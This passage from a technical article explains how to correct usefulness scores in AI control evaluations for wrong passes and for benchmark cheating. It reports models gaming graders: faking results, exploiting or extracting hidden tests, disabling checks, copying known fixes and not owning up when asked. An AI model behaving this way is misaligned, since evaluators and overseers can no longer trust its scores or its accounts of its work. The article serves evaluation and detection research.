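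Thaman's exploit rates are shares of all runs, and an exploit can produce a correct result, so the rates are not values of *f*. In one run, o3 found a file of precomputed answers in the task folder and copied them, and they passed the hidden check. In another, R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions, found that it only looked for certain files and numbers, and submitted an empty model file with made-up results, which passed the visible check but failed the hidden one. Only the second is clearly a wrong pass, but an evaluator who wants to know how the model would do without an answer file should not count the first as a success either.

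### Why the trends disagree

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the evidence mixed on whether more capable models reward hack more often. It cites SpecBench, where weaker models have larger gaps, and ImpossibleBench, where more capable models cheat more often. But these results do not contradict each other, because SpecBench mostly measures shallow work and ImpossibleBench measures only cheating.

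An audit by the data company Scale AI shows why it matters to distinguish them. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, used language models to review 3,810 passing runs. They called a pass unearned if the work did not reflect the ability the task was meant to test, and a violation if there was also evidence that the model had knowingly taken a shortcut to get credit. The table gives their SWE-bench Pro results as shares of the tasks each model passed, within a set chosen to make models from the same developer comparable.

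| Model | Violations | Other unearned passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 2% | 28% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% | 2% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 0% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% | 0% | 11% |

The oldest OpenAI model had many unearned passes but little sign of cheating. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had almost no unearned passes but a great many violations, and the newest model had few of either. Violations by the Anthropic models also rose and then fell, peaking with Fable 5. Whether stronger models appear to cheat more or less therefore depends on which models a study includes.

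In most of the violations, the model found the real fix in the project's version history and copied it. A copied fix may well work, but it is weak evidence of what the model could do with a new bug. Luo and colleagues also warn that the models did not all have the same access to version history and the internet, so some of the fall may be due to the test environment. Violation rates also varied greatly between benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol's was 68% on SWE-bench Pro, 13% on Terminal-Bench and 4% on a test-writing benchmark.

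A model that stops cheating can look less capable. Fable 5.1 passed 36 of 70 SWE-bench Pro tasks, while Fable 5 passed 52. In the comparable set, Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, which had committed violations on 12 of those 13. Nearly all of this drop would appear as lost ability in a usefulness score.

The evidence on shallow solutions is fairly consistent. A weak model's passes are wrong more often than a stronger model's, and the gap between the two models shrinks when the tasks are easy or the visible tests are so weak that every model passes. On hard tasks with hidden tests, the stronger model has more nearly correct solutions that pass, and the gap widens.

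A developer cannot predict from ability alone whether deliberate exploits will make the gap between the untrusted and trusted models look too wide or too narrow. The gap looks too wide if the untrusted model cheats more, as R1-Zero did compared with V3, and too narrow if the trusted model cheats more. A weak trusted model may cheat more overall because more of the tasks are hard for it, even if it cheats less than the untrusted model on tasks that are equally hard for both.

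The shares of wrong passes that Luo and colleagues found on SWE-bench Pro are large enough to change a developer's decision. Suppose the trusted model passes 50 of 100 tasks and the untrusted model passes 80. The measured gap is 30 tasks, but the gap after removing wrong passes depends on which of the models in the study these two resemble.

| Trusted model resembles | Untrusted model resembles | Tasks earned by each | True gap |
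|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex | GPT-6 Astra | 35 and 77 | 42 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 and 24 | −11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 15 and 77 | 62 |

In the second row, the developer would be better off using the trusted model alone. In the third row, the untrusted model is worth twice as much as the scores indicate, because the trusted model comes from a generation that cheated heavily. Evaluators could easily get such a pair by using last year's strongest model as this year's trusted one.

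## What evaluators have seen when frontier models cheat on scored tasks

Evaluators also run into cheating when they are only trying to measure what a model can do, and they then have to decide how to count the runs in which the model cheated. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a 68% violation rate on SWE-bench Pro in Scale AI's audit, that decision changed the result by a factor of more than twenty. METR (2026) tested the model before its release and published the results in June.

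### One model, three time horizons

METR expresses a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR first estimates how long each task takes a person, usually by paying skilled people to do it. The model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

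In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method the task did not allow. On one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

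| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Scored that way, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. It is also below Claude Mythos Preview, which had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. If cheating counts as success, GPT-5.6 Sol is far ahead of both.

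METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is also hard to believe, since METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing models. OpenAI provided those benchmark scores, and its legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Why discarding flagged runs is not neutral

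Although discarding the flagged runs neither rewards nor punishes the model for cheating, it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, because GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated in every run METR had on them. The curve was then based mostly on shorter tasks, which gave little information about the task length at which success falls to 50%. That is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

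METR had few long tasks to lose to cheating. When it enlarged its task set in January 2026, only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those. The Decoder reports only five tasks of 16 hours or more. METR has since added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but they will help only if models attempt enough of them without cheating.

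Usefulness scores have the same weakness. The trusted and untrusted models both usually pass the easy tasks, so the gap between them comes mainly from the hard ones. Thaman found that models cheat more when honest work gets harder, so discarding flagged runs tends to remove the tasks that account for most of the gap.

Suppose an evaluation has 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones. The trusted model never cheats and solves 45 easy tasks and 5 hard ones. The untrusted model solves 54 of the easy tasks. On the hard tasks, it solves 12 and fails 4 without cheating, and it passes the tests on the other 24 by cheating, without producing working code.

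| Treatment of the 24 runs with cheating | Untrusted model | Trusted model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| Discard for the untrusted model only | 87% | 50% | 37 points |
| Drop the same 24 tasks for both models | 87% | 62% | 25 points |
| Count as failures | 66% | 50% | 16 points |

Discarding the 24 tasks on which the untrusted model cheated leaves 66 successes out of 76, or 87%. The model would have the same score with those tasks included if it had solved 21 of them. It solved only 12 of the other 16 hard tasks, and at that rate it would have solved 18 of the 24. Even 18 could be too high, because the model may have cheated on the tasks it found hardest.

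The third row assumes that the trusted model's five successes on hard tasks are spread evenly, so it loses three of them. Dropping the same tasks for both models at least means they are scored on the same set, but that set is easier than the one the evaluator chose.

Counting the cheating as failure correctly measures how much useful work the untrusted model did, but it may understate what the model could have done honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts measures neither. It also doesn't match any value of the penalty *k*, because it changes the set of tasks instead of how much a wrong pass counts.

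Discarding flagged runs can also make a good protocol look bad. Suppose a protocol recognises the 24 cheating runs and hands those tasks to the trusted model, which solves 3 of them. The protocol solves 69 tasks, 3 more than the untrusted model alone, and produces no flagged runs. An evaluator who discards flagged runs would compare the protocol's 69 out of 100 with the untrusted model's 66 out of 76 and conclude that the protocol reduced usefulness from 87% to 69%. Most of the apparent loss comes from putting 24 hard tasks back into the score.

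### When cheating is rare

The choice of rule matters much less when a model seldom cheats. In late 2025, CAISI published the results of a search for cheating in its old evaluation logs. A language model did the search, and people confirmed every case of successful cheating. CAISI looked for grader gaming and for "solution contamination", in which a model finds information about the answer that it would not have in real use.

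Among 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, CAISI found five that OpenAI's o4-mini had passed by fitting its code to the tests. In one, a check in the code failed when a set of keys overlapped with their values. The bug report suggested removing the duplicates, but o4-mini disabled the check. CAISI found no such cases for GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4 or DeepSeek's R1-0528. On two other tasks, o3 looked up a newer version of the project and read how its developers had fixed the bug.

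These numbers are far below the one in five found by the 2026 audit of the same benchmark, which counted passing patches that failed stronger tests. CAISI looked only for code that would clearly fail in the real project, so it would not have counted most shallow solutions. Its results suggest that deliberate cheating added very little to the scores of 2025 models on this benchmark.

CAISI also found cheating on tasks that do not use unit tests. In one cybersecurity task, GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular software flaw to make a server stop responding. Instead, it overloaded the server with random data. The grader recorded a success because it checked only whether the server had stopped responding.

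Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. For example, o4-mini edited test files in eight cases on SWE-bench Verified, but the edits didn't affect its score because the benchmark restores the original tests before scoring. The rate of attempted cheating is therefore a poor estimate of the number of wrong solutions that pass.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests that evaluators may discard runs with cheating when they are rare, but should consider automatically marking them as failures when they are common. Discarding them is reasonable in a case like o4-mini's, because a few cheats barely change the score however they are counted. If a model passes 300 of 498 tasks and five of those passes are cheats, its score is 60.2% with the cheats counted as successes, 59.8% with them discarded and 59.2% with them counted as failures.

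Cheating can be rare overall and still common on the hard tasks. METR's 228 tasks, with six attempts at each, give 1,368 runs. Twelve flagged runs would be less than 1% of the total, but they could be all the runs on two of the five longest tasks. An evaluator should check how common cheating is on the hard tasks before discarding any runs.

Evaluators also need clear rules before they can say which runs involved cheating. CAISI found that its instructions were inconsistent. It had not told models that searching for published solutions to one set of security puzzles was forbidden. On another benchmark, it had forbidden them to look up any additional information about a flaw, although it considered reading the software's source code reasonable. After CAISI rewrote the instructions, its reviewing program raised fewer false alarms.

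Loopholes favour models that use them, and NIST points out that this effectively penalises models that keep closer to the intent of the task.

### Copied fixes on SWE-bench Pro

By mid-2026, cheating was no longer rare on some coding benchmarks. Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, audited 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting on SWE-bench Pro. A second model read each run without knowing whether it had passed. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. It usually found the fix on the public web, and less often in the project's version history, which came with the task.

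As in Scale AI's audit, the copied code probably works, so these are not wrong solutions that pass the tests, but they are weak evidence of how well the model would fix new bugs.

Cursor then ran the benchmark again with the version history removed and internet access restricted, and Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the 63% of successes with copied fixes had counted as failures, the first score would have been about 32%. The model scored more than twice that with little chance to retrieve the fixes, so it could evidently solve many of the bugs whose fixes it had copied. For this model, counting the copied fixes as successes overstated its ability by 14 points, and counting them as failures would have understated it by about 41.

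The restrictions may also have blocked legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation, so copying may not account for all 14 points. Even so, a second run with the shortcut closed gives a result for every task, which no method of counting the flagged runs can do.

The two runs also show that retrieval can widen the gap between two models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark in several programming languages, Opus 4.8 fell from 91.2% to 82.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 hardly changed, going from 76.3% to 76.1%. The gap between them shrank from about 15 points to about 6. If Opus 4.6 were the trusted model and Opus 4.8 the untrusted one, more than half of the apparent benefit of using the untrusted model would disappear.

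Closing the shortcuts can also widen the gap between the trusted and untrusted models. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0% on SWE-bench Pro without the shortcuts. With Composer 2.5 as the trusted model and Opus 4.8 as the untrusted one, the gap would grow from 12.4 points to 19.0.

Cursor has a commercial interest in how people compare coding models, and Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own. But the audit also reflected badly on Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, whose score fell more than any other model's on SWE-bench Pro. Academic work supports the audit's findings. In *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the benchmark, one of the highest-ranked models lost 21.48 points after the researchers closed the leaks.

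### What the detected rates leave out

All of these audits can miss cheating. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) therefore treats its detected rates as lower bounds. The institute used a language model to search for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where it had not prompted any model to cheat. Every model it examined tried to cheat at least some of the time, with no clear trend by ability. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

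When asked, the models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described these attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either, so a reviewer has to examine what a model did as well as what it wrote.

Even when an evaluator counts every detected case of cheating as a failure, missed cases leave wrong passes in the score. This correction can also make a comparison between models less accurate. Suppose the untrusted and trusted models each get 20 wrong passes by cheating, so the gap between their scores is correct. If reviewers catch 10 of the untrusted model's cheats and 18 of the trusted model's, the corrected gap is 8 tasks too wide. This could happen if the stronger, untrusted model's cheating is harder to spot.

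Detected cheating could therefore fall without models cheating less. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was fairly open, and said it might worry more about a future model that showed much less misconduct, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

Cheating rates also depend on the instructions, as they did in ImpossibleBench. In METR's 2025 results, reproduced by Rogero, one model setup cheated in 80% of attempts under the original prompt. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and asking the model not to reward hack lowered it to 70%. Asking it to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended raised it to 95%. In Cursor's tests, attempts to cheat increased when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

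Control protocols often change a model's instructions, for example by asking it to revise a solution or try again. An evaluator who has measured only how often the untrusted model cheats when it works alone cannot assume that it cheats equally often inside the protocol.

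## How held-out tests and hand checks can correct the score

To find wrong solutions that passed the unit tests, an evaluator can run hidden tests, ask another model to read the code, check whether the test files have changed, or have people review the solutions. Gabor and colleagues used all four methods on the same programs in EvilGenie, so their results show what each one finds and misses.

### What a random sample of tests finds

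EvilGenie has 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. For each, an agent had ten minutes to work in a folder with the problem statement, a solution template, the visible test cases and the script that ran them. It could read, edit and run all four files, so it could easily copy answers or change the tests. The held-out tests were the random sample described earlier.

Three commercial agents attempted every problem: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A person reviewed a solution if it passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one, if the test files had changed, or if any of five judging models flagged it as possible cheating. The table gives the final classification for the 145 problems with sound tests. A partial shortcut is a program that handles many of the tested inputs in a structured way but does not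 solve the general problem.

| | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 112 | 61 | 85 |
| Honest but incorrect | 31 | 51 | 54 |
| Special-casing | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Partial shortcut | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Changed or deleted the test script | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Many of the incorrect programs failed the visible tests, so they would not have raised a usefulness score. The next table covers the 276 solutions that passed all the visible tests.

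| | Passed the held-out tests | Failed a held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts | 258 | 4 |
| Special-casing | 0 | 2 |
| Partial shortcuts | 3 | 3 |
| Changed or deleted the test script | 6 | 0 |

Gabor and colleagues found that held-out tests added little help in detecting cheating. Four of the nine solutions that failed a held-out test were honest attempts, and three partial shortcuts passed every test.

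The held-out tests look better for correcting a usefulness score. Three of the four honest programs were too slow, and the fourth missed an unusual case. A programming contest would reject all four, so they should fail the held-out tests too. By that standard, 12 known wrong solutions passed the visible tests, and the held-out tests removed 9 of them. For Claude Code, *f* fell from 11% to 4%. Codex led Claude Code by 44 problems on the visible tests, by 48 with the held-out tests added, and by 51 after human review.

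Twelve is a minimum because people only spot-checked the solutions that no method had flagged, and no method would have flagged an honest program with a fault that no test covers.

The judging models received only the problem statement and the final code. On problems with sound tests, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no known errors and GPT-5 raised one false alarm, though the set contained only 12 examples of cheating. The judges were asked to classify whether the code was an honest attempt, not whether it worked, so they would probably miss a program that is merely too slow. Gabor and colleagues note that judges did much worse on SWE-bench tasks in ImpossibleBench than on short contest problems.

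Checking for changed test files was the least useful way to correct the score. It flagged only the six Gemini CLI solutions, and all six were correct.

### What makes held-out tests strong

Randomly holding back tests cannot make a benchmark stricter, because the visible and held-out tests together are the original tests. A faulty program written in good faith that would have passed all of them will still pass.

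Held-out tests can catch shallow solutions only if they use a different kind of input from the visible tests. The table illustrates this with the leap-year task, showing the results of three wrong functions on six possible tests.

| Wrong function | 2000 | 2023 | 2024 | 1900 | 2028 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table for 2000, 2023 and 2024 | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
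| Divisible by 4 | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Divisible by 4 but not by 100 | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Together, the tests for 2000, 1900 and 2028 reject all three functions. The tests for 2023 and 2024 reject none of them, and a test for 2032 would add no information because it rejects exactly what 2028 rejects. Adding a hundred more ordinary years would make the test set look thorough but would not catch either of the last two functions.

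*How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses tables like this, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, to work out how many tests a problem needs. It treats a test as redundant if its column is a combination of other columns. The number of columns that remain is the table's rank, and that many well-chosen tests are enough to tell all the known mistakes apart. The rank was below 20 for most of the paper's contest problems, but close to 30 for some.

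More tests help if they are varied. *OJBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scored models on contest problems using growing subsets of the organisers' own tests, which numbered about 32 per problem. Every model's score fell as tests were added. SpecBench instead tested combinations of features that the visible tests had exercised separately.

Evaluators can also design tests to reject known wrong solutions. The 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified did this with deliberately faulty patches. Luo, Huang and colleagues selected 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems from about 2.2 million contest submissions, choosing programs that failed different combinations of tests. They had 13 language models write new tests by five methods. Tests from the best combination of model and method rejected 63% of the wrong programs.

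An easier collection of wrong programs would have hidden this weakness. On a sample of 100 problems, one set of model-written tests rejected nearly all the programs in the unfiltered collection but only a little over half of the selected ones. Most programs in the unfiltered collection make common, obvious mistakes that almost any test catches. Evaluators should therefore measure a test set's strength on varied and plausible mistakes, preferably ones made by the models under evaluation.

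How a model wrote tests mattered more than which model wrote them. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's tests rejected 19% of the selected wrong programs when it wrote the inputs and expected answers directly. They rejected 58% when it wrote programs to generate random and extreme inputs and a known correct solution supplied the answers.

### Keeping the grader out of reach

Hidden tests are no use if the model can influence the grading. The evaluator should run them after the model has finished, in a separate environment with clean copies of the test files. Gupta and Joshi cite a benchmark of tool-using agents in which tightening the graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without changing the success rate.

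A model can also influence the grader through the numbers its program reports. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, one task was to write software that simulates fluid flow. The grader was hidden, but for one error measure it accepted the value the program reported. One submission was a 134-line program that simulated nothing. It evaluated formulas printed in the task description and always reported an error of zero. After the researchers corrected the name of one output, the program passed every check. The remedy is to recalculate such numbers from the program's output, as the researchers had done for a task on chip layout.

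That was one of the two defects that let incorrect work pass in the study. The other was a rule that gave full marks for passing 90% of the cases. Under that rule, a circuit-design program received full marks for passing 12 of 13 cases, although the thirteenth proved that its output was wrong.

### Testing the grader before using it

A grader is a program and needs its own tests. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) describes a "hardened" test runner built for 421 short Python problems from HumanEval and MBPP. The runner records a pass only if it receives a success signal after the tests have finished, so a program that exits early does not pass. It also saves its own function for writing results before the model's code runs, which makes that function harder to replace. An earlier scorer in the same project could load HumanEval's test function without running it, and would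 then record passes for programs it had never tested.

Fetanat checked the runner on all 421 reference solutions, which passed, and on a set of deliberately bad programs, which all failed. The bad programs included ones that returned nothing, exited cleanly or forged the success signal. Fetanat warns that the runner would still not be secure against determined attacks.

Neither group reveals much about ordinary mistakes. A program that returns nothing is easy to reject, so the bad programs should also include plausible ones, such as a leap-year function that checks only for divisibility by 4.

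Checking tests against reference solutions can also miss wrong fails, where the tests reject a correct solution. The MBPP problems do not specify a function name, but the tests require a particular one. The reference solutions use that name, so they pass. In Fetanat's runs, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B passed at least once in 128 attempts on only 12% of the MBPP problems. When Fetanat added the required names to the prompts and generated new answers, the figure rose to 79%. An evaluator can catch this kind of fault by also running the tests on correct solutions written by people who have seen only the task description.

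### When correct work fails

Most of the 28 grader defects in the software-revival study caused correct work to be rejected, and in all but one case the researchers had first blamed the model. They then developed several checks that also apply to other benchmarks.

The first check was to solve each case by the method the task prescribed and see whether the result was accurate enough to pass. That method could not meet four of the accuracy limits. Running the reference program had not revealed this, because the reference and the grader could share the same assumptions.

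The researchers also looked for models that failed in the same way. Three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that differed from the reference, which had applied a scale factor that the task description never mentioned. However, agreement between models does not always mean the reference is wrong. In another case, four programs computed the same area but the reference was right, because the code that generated it had repaired a self-crossing shape before measuring it and the grading code had not.

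Checking a reference program against expected answers that it generated can't reveal its errors. One grader for industrial control software had the wrong timing for a signal change, which contradicted an example in its own task description. The researchers noticed only when three models produced identical output, one step earlier than the reference. They now recommend working out a few answers by hand.

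Wrong fails are a particular risk when an evaluator strengthens a benchmark, because new tests can require more than the task does, as some tests did in the SWE-bench Verified audit. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 61.9% of the repair tests written by a language model were defective and rejected even the reference patch. In another study they review, stronger tests for MBPP rejected many programs that the original tests had accepted, but only about half of those programs were wrong on inspection. Someone therefore still has to read a sample of the solutions.

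### Correcting the score with a formula

An evaluator who knows how often the tests make each kind of error can solve *U* = *f* + (*s* − *f*)*c* for the true success rate, *c*.

c = (U − f) / (s − f)

This is Rogan and Gladen's correction, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the same form for language models that grade answers. The correction requires *s* to be greater than *f*.

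In the base case, the untrusted model scores 80%, *f* is 50% and *s* is 100%. The corrected score is (80 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 60%, which is the model's true success rate.

In practice, *f* and *s* are estimates. The evaluator has people judge a sample of solutions, then calculates *f* from the incorrect ones and *s* from the correct ones. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected score. In the notation used here, with *n* test results, *m₀* hand-checked incorrect solutions and *m₁* hand-checked correct ones, it is

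variance of c = [U(1 − U)/n + (1 − c)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + c² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

The three terms in the square brackets come from the score, from *f* and from *s*. Dividing by (*s* − *f*)² magnifies all three when the tests are poor at telling right solutions from wrong ones. This division doubles the margin of error if *s* − *f* is 0.5, as in the base case, and multiplies it by ten if *s* − *f* is 0.1.

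### Checking only the passes

A simpler correction uses a random sample of the passing solutions. If *g* is the share of the sample that people judge correct, and the tests reject no correct work, then

c = g × U

If 75% of the sampled passes are correct, a score of 80 becomes 60. The 95% margin of error is about 10 points with 50 checks and about 5 with 200. These margins assume the sample is a small part of all the passes. On a benchmark of 500 tasks with 400 passes, checking 200 of the passes would give a margin of 3 or 4 points for the score on those 500 tasks.

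Checking only the solutions that pass uses reviewers' time well, because the tests have already identified most of the wrong ones. The table compares this approach with two alternatives in the base case, for a large benchmark whose tests reject no correct solutions.

| How the evaluator uses the checks | Margin with 50 checks | Margin with 200 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Check random passing solutions and calculate *g* × *U* | 10 points | 5 points |
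| Check random solutions and ignore the tests | 14 points | 7 points |
| Check random solutions, estimate *f* and use the formula | 18 points | 9 points |

The formula does worst here because *f* is so high. Lee and colleagues tried seven language models as judges of chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for the formula to do better than using the same number of human verdicts directly. The formula is more useful when a large earlier audit has measured *f* for the same model, tests and setup, because new scores then need no new checks.

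Checking only the passes leaves out correct work among the failures. An evaluator can correct for this by also checking a smaller sample of failing solutions. If *h* is the share of those that are really correct, then

c = gU + h(1 − U)

In the example, if 5% of the failing solutions are correct, the estimate rises from 60 to 61. METR's maintainers found few valid patches among the failures they reviewed, so on benchmarks like SWE-bench Verified, most of the checks should be on solutions that passed.

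Some solutions will be impossible to classify, as Wang, Pradel and Liu found. The evaluator should calculate the score twice, once counting these solutions as correct and once counting them as wrong.

### Why each model and protocol needs its own sample

Evaluators need to measure the error rates separately for each model, because the rates can differ widely. In the base case, *f* is about 7% for the trusted model and 50% for the untrusted one. Using the trusted model's rate for both would give the untrusted model a corrected score of 78 instead of 60. Using the untrusted model's rate for the trusted model would give a success rate of −30%, which is impossible.

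Fiedler found the same problem in real data. In the biology comparison described earlier, one grader wrongly scored Gemma 12.7 points below Qwen. Correcting both scores with the same pair of error rates widened the gap to 33.0 points. Using separate rates for each model brought the estimated gap close to zero, but its 95% interval ran from −64 to +53 points because the grader could hardly distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

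Error rates measured on an old model can also be badly out of date. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a language model checked answers without a reference, and the checker's *f* rose from 32% to 83% as the models producing the answers became stronger.

The simpler correction is even less transferable, because *g* depends on the true success rate as well as on *f*.

Protocols need their own samples for the same reason. In the first editing example, 59 of the 67 passing solutions (88%) were correct. An evaluator who applied the untrusted model's rate of 75% would correct the protocol's score to 50 instead of 59, and would conclude that editing loses ten tasks instead of one.

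### Comparing protocols that are close together

Hand-checking a separate sample for each protocol is too imprecise to detect small differences between protocols. With 200 checks on each of two protocols like the ones above, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points. Reducing it to 3 points would take more than 1,000 checks on each.

Pairing the checks by task greatly reduces this number, because two protocols often submit the same solution. In the deferral example, the protocol keeps the untrusted model's solutions to 80 of the 100 tasks, and any faults in them affect both scores equally. Only the other 20 tasks affect the comparison. The untrusted model has 20 passing solutions to those tasks and the trusted model has 5, so a reviewer needs to read only 25 solutions. Five of the untrusted model's solutions and 4 of the trusted model's are correct, so deferral reduces the number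 of correct solutions to these 100 tasks by exactly one.

The comparison takes this little work only if both protocols use the same saved solutions. If the evaluator runs the untrusted model again for each protocol, nearly every solution will be different.

Pairing also helps when the solutions differ, since some tasks are hard for every model. Fetanat compared two versions of a model on each of the 421 Python problems. The shares they solved differed by 15.9 points, with a margin of about 4. If each version had attempted a separate set of the same size, the margin would have been about 6.

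### Re-scoring a tradeoff curve

An evaluator can combine these methods to re-score a control evaluation. The original runs are enough if the evaluator saved the solutions.

1. Collect every final solution from the trusted model alone, the untrusted model alone and each protocol setting, along with its original test result. Decide in advance how to treat runs in which the model cheated.
2. Write held-out tests with new kinds of input and tests aimed at plausible mistakes. Check that they accept several independent correct solutions to each task and reject a varied set of wrong ones.
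3. Run the held-out tests on all the saved solutions in an environment the models could not reach. If a protocol uses test results to choose between solutions, leave that step as it was and change only the final scoring.
4. Have people check a random sample of the remaining passes from each model and each protocol setting, and a smaller sample of the failures, including solutions that only the held-out tests rejected. The reviewers should not know which model or protocol produced a solution. Where two settings are close, check the tasks on which their solutions differ.
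5. Calculate the corrected scores and their margins of error, with doubtful solutions counted both ways.
6. Recalculate normalised usefulness from the corrected scores of the protocol and both models.
7. Plot the original and corrected curves on the same axes, and report how many solutions people checked and how many they judged correct, wrong or doubtful.

The margins in step 5 have to include the uncertainty in both the hand checks and the test results. One way to do this is the bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times and recalculates the result each time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to use it with the Rogan and Gladen correction. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers redrew whole scientific papers, since comments on the same paper are related, and redrew both of the grader's error rates. A control evaluator would redraw whole tasks,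 because all the solutions to a task face the same tests.

The corrected curve moves only horizontally, because the safety scores come from separate runs.

Re-scoring deferral takes few checks if every threshold uses the same saved solutions, because each point on the curve is then a different mixture of the same two sets, one from each model. In the base case, the two models have 80 and 35 passing solutions, so checking those 115 gives the corrected usefulness at every threshold. Editing requires more checks because each edited program is new code that must be checked separately.

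Checks need to be particularly precise when usefulness is normalised. In the base case, the true gap between the two models is 30 tasks, so an error of 5 tasks in a protocol's corrected score changes its normalised usefulness by 0.17. If the margin of error is too wide to rank two protocols, the evaluator should report them as tied.

The studies described here re-grade ordinary coding benchmarks or test the graders. None re-scores a control benchmark, so they do not show how far correcting the scores would move the tradeoff curve. A published re-scoring of a control benchmark may exist.
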